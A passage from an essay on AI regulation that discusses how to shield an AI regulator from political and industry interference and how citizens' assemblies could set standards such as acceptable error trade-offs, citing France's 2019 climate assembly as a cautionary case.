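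The usual protections against political interference are fixed terms that outlast a president, members from both parties, and funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. In the United States these are weaker than they look. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had fixed terms and seats for both parties, but President Trump still dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. Voters, though, couldn't correct a regulator completely beyond politicians' reach if it served the industry or blocked useful systems for no good reason.

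Presidents and large companies have more reason to try to control an oversight body that can take products off the market than one that only publishes research, because a withdrawal can cost billions. Reformers who want an AI regulator with the FDA's powers should therefore settle how its leaders are appointed and dismissed before they give it those powers. Making its test methods public would also help. If a new administration reversed a decision about a program that reads scans, other experts could repeat the test to check whether the evidence had changed.

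### What the public can decide

Kerasidou and colleagues complain that officials make decisions for the public and then try to persuade people to accept them. One remedy is to involve people earlier, through lay committee members or a citizens' assembly. The OECD found that people who feel they have a say trust their government far more, which is encouraging but doesn't show that having a say causes trust.

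Participation fits with Knowles and Richards' argument if the public sets the standards and experts do the checking. Randomly chosen residents can't find a hidden fault in a model, but they can discuss how many missed tumours to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, which decisions should always have a human option, and whether a false tip to the police should count as a reportable incident. Computer scientists have no special authority on these questions of value. Because a random sample includes supporters of every party, its advice may also survive a change of government better than a minister's would.

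In an assembly of 150 people, only those 150 have the experience of being heard. Everyone else has to trust an assembly that most of them will know very little about. The organisers also choose the question and the experts. If a company pays for the event and asks only how to introduce an AI system, the participants can't say that they don't want it.

A government that asks for advice and then ignores it may end up less trusted than if it had never asked. In 2019 France gathered 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He rejected some, and his government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they graded the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. An AI regulator can avoid that mistake by stating in advance which decisions citizens will make and which they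 will only advise on, and by answering each recommendation in public.
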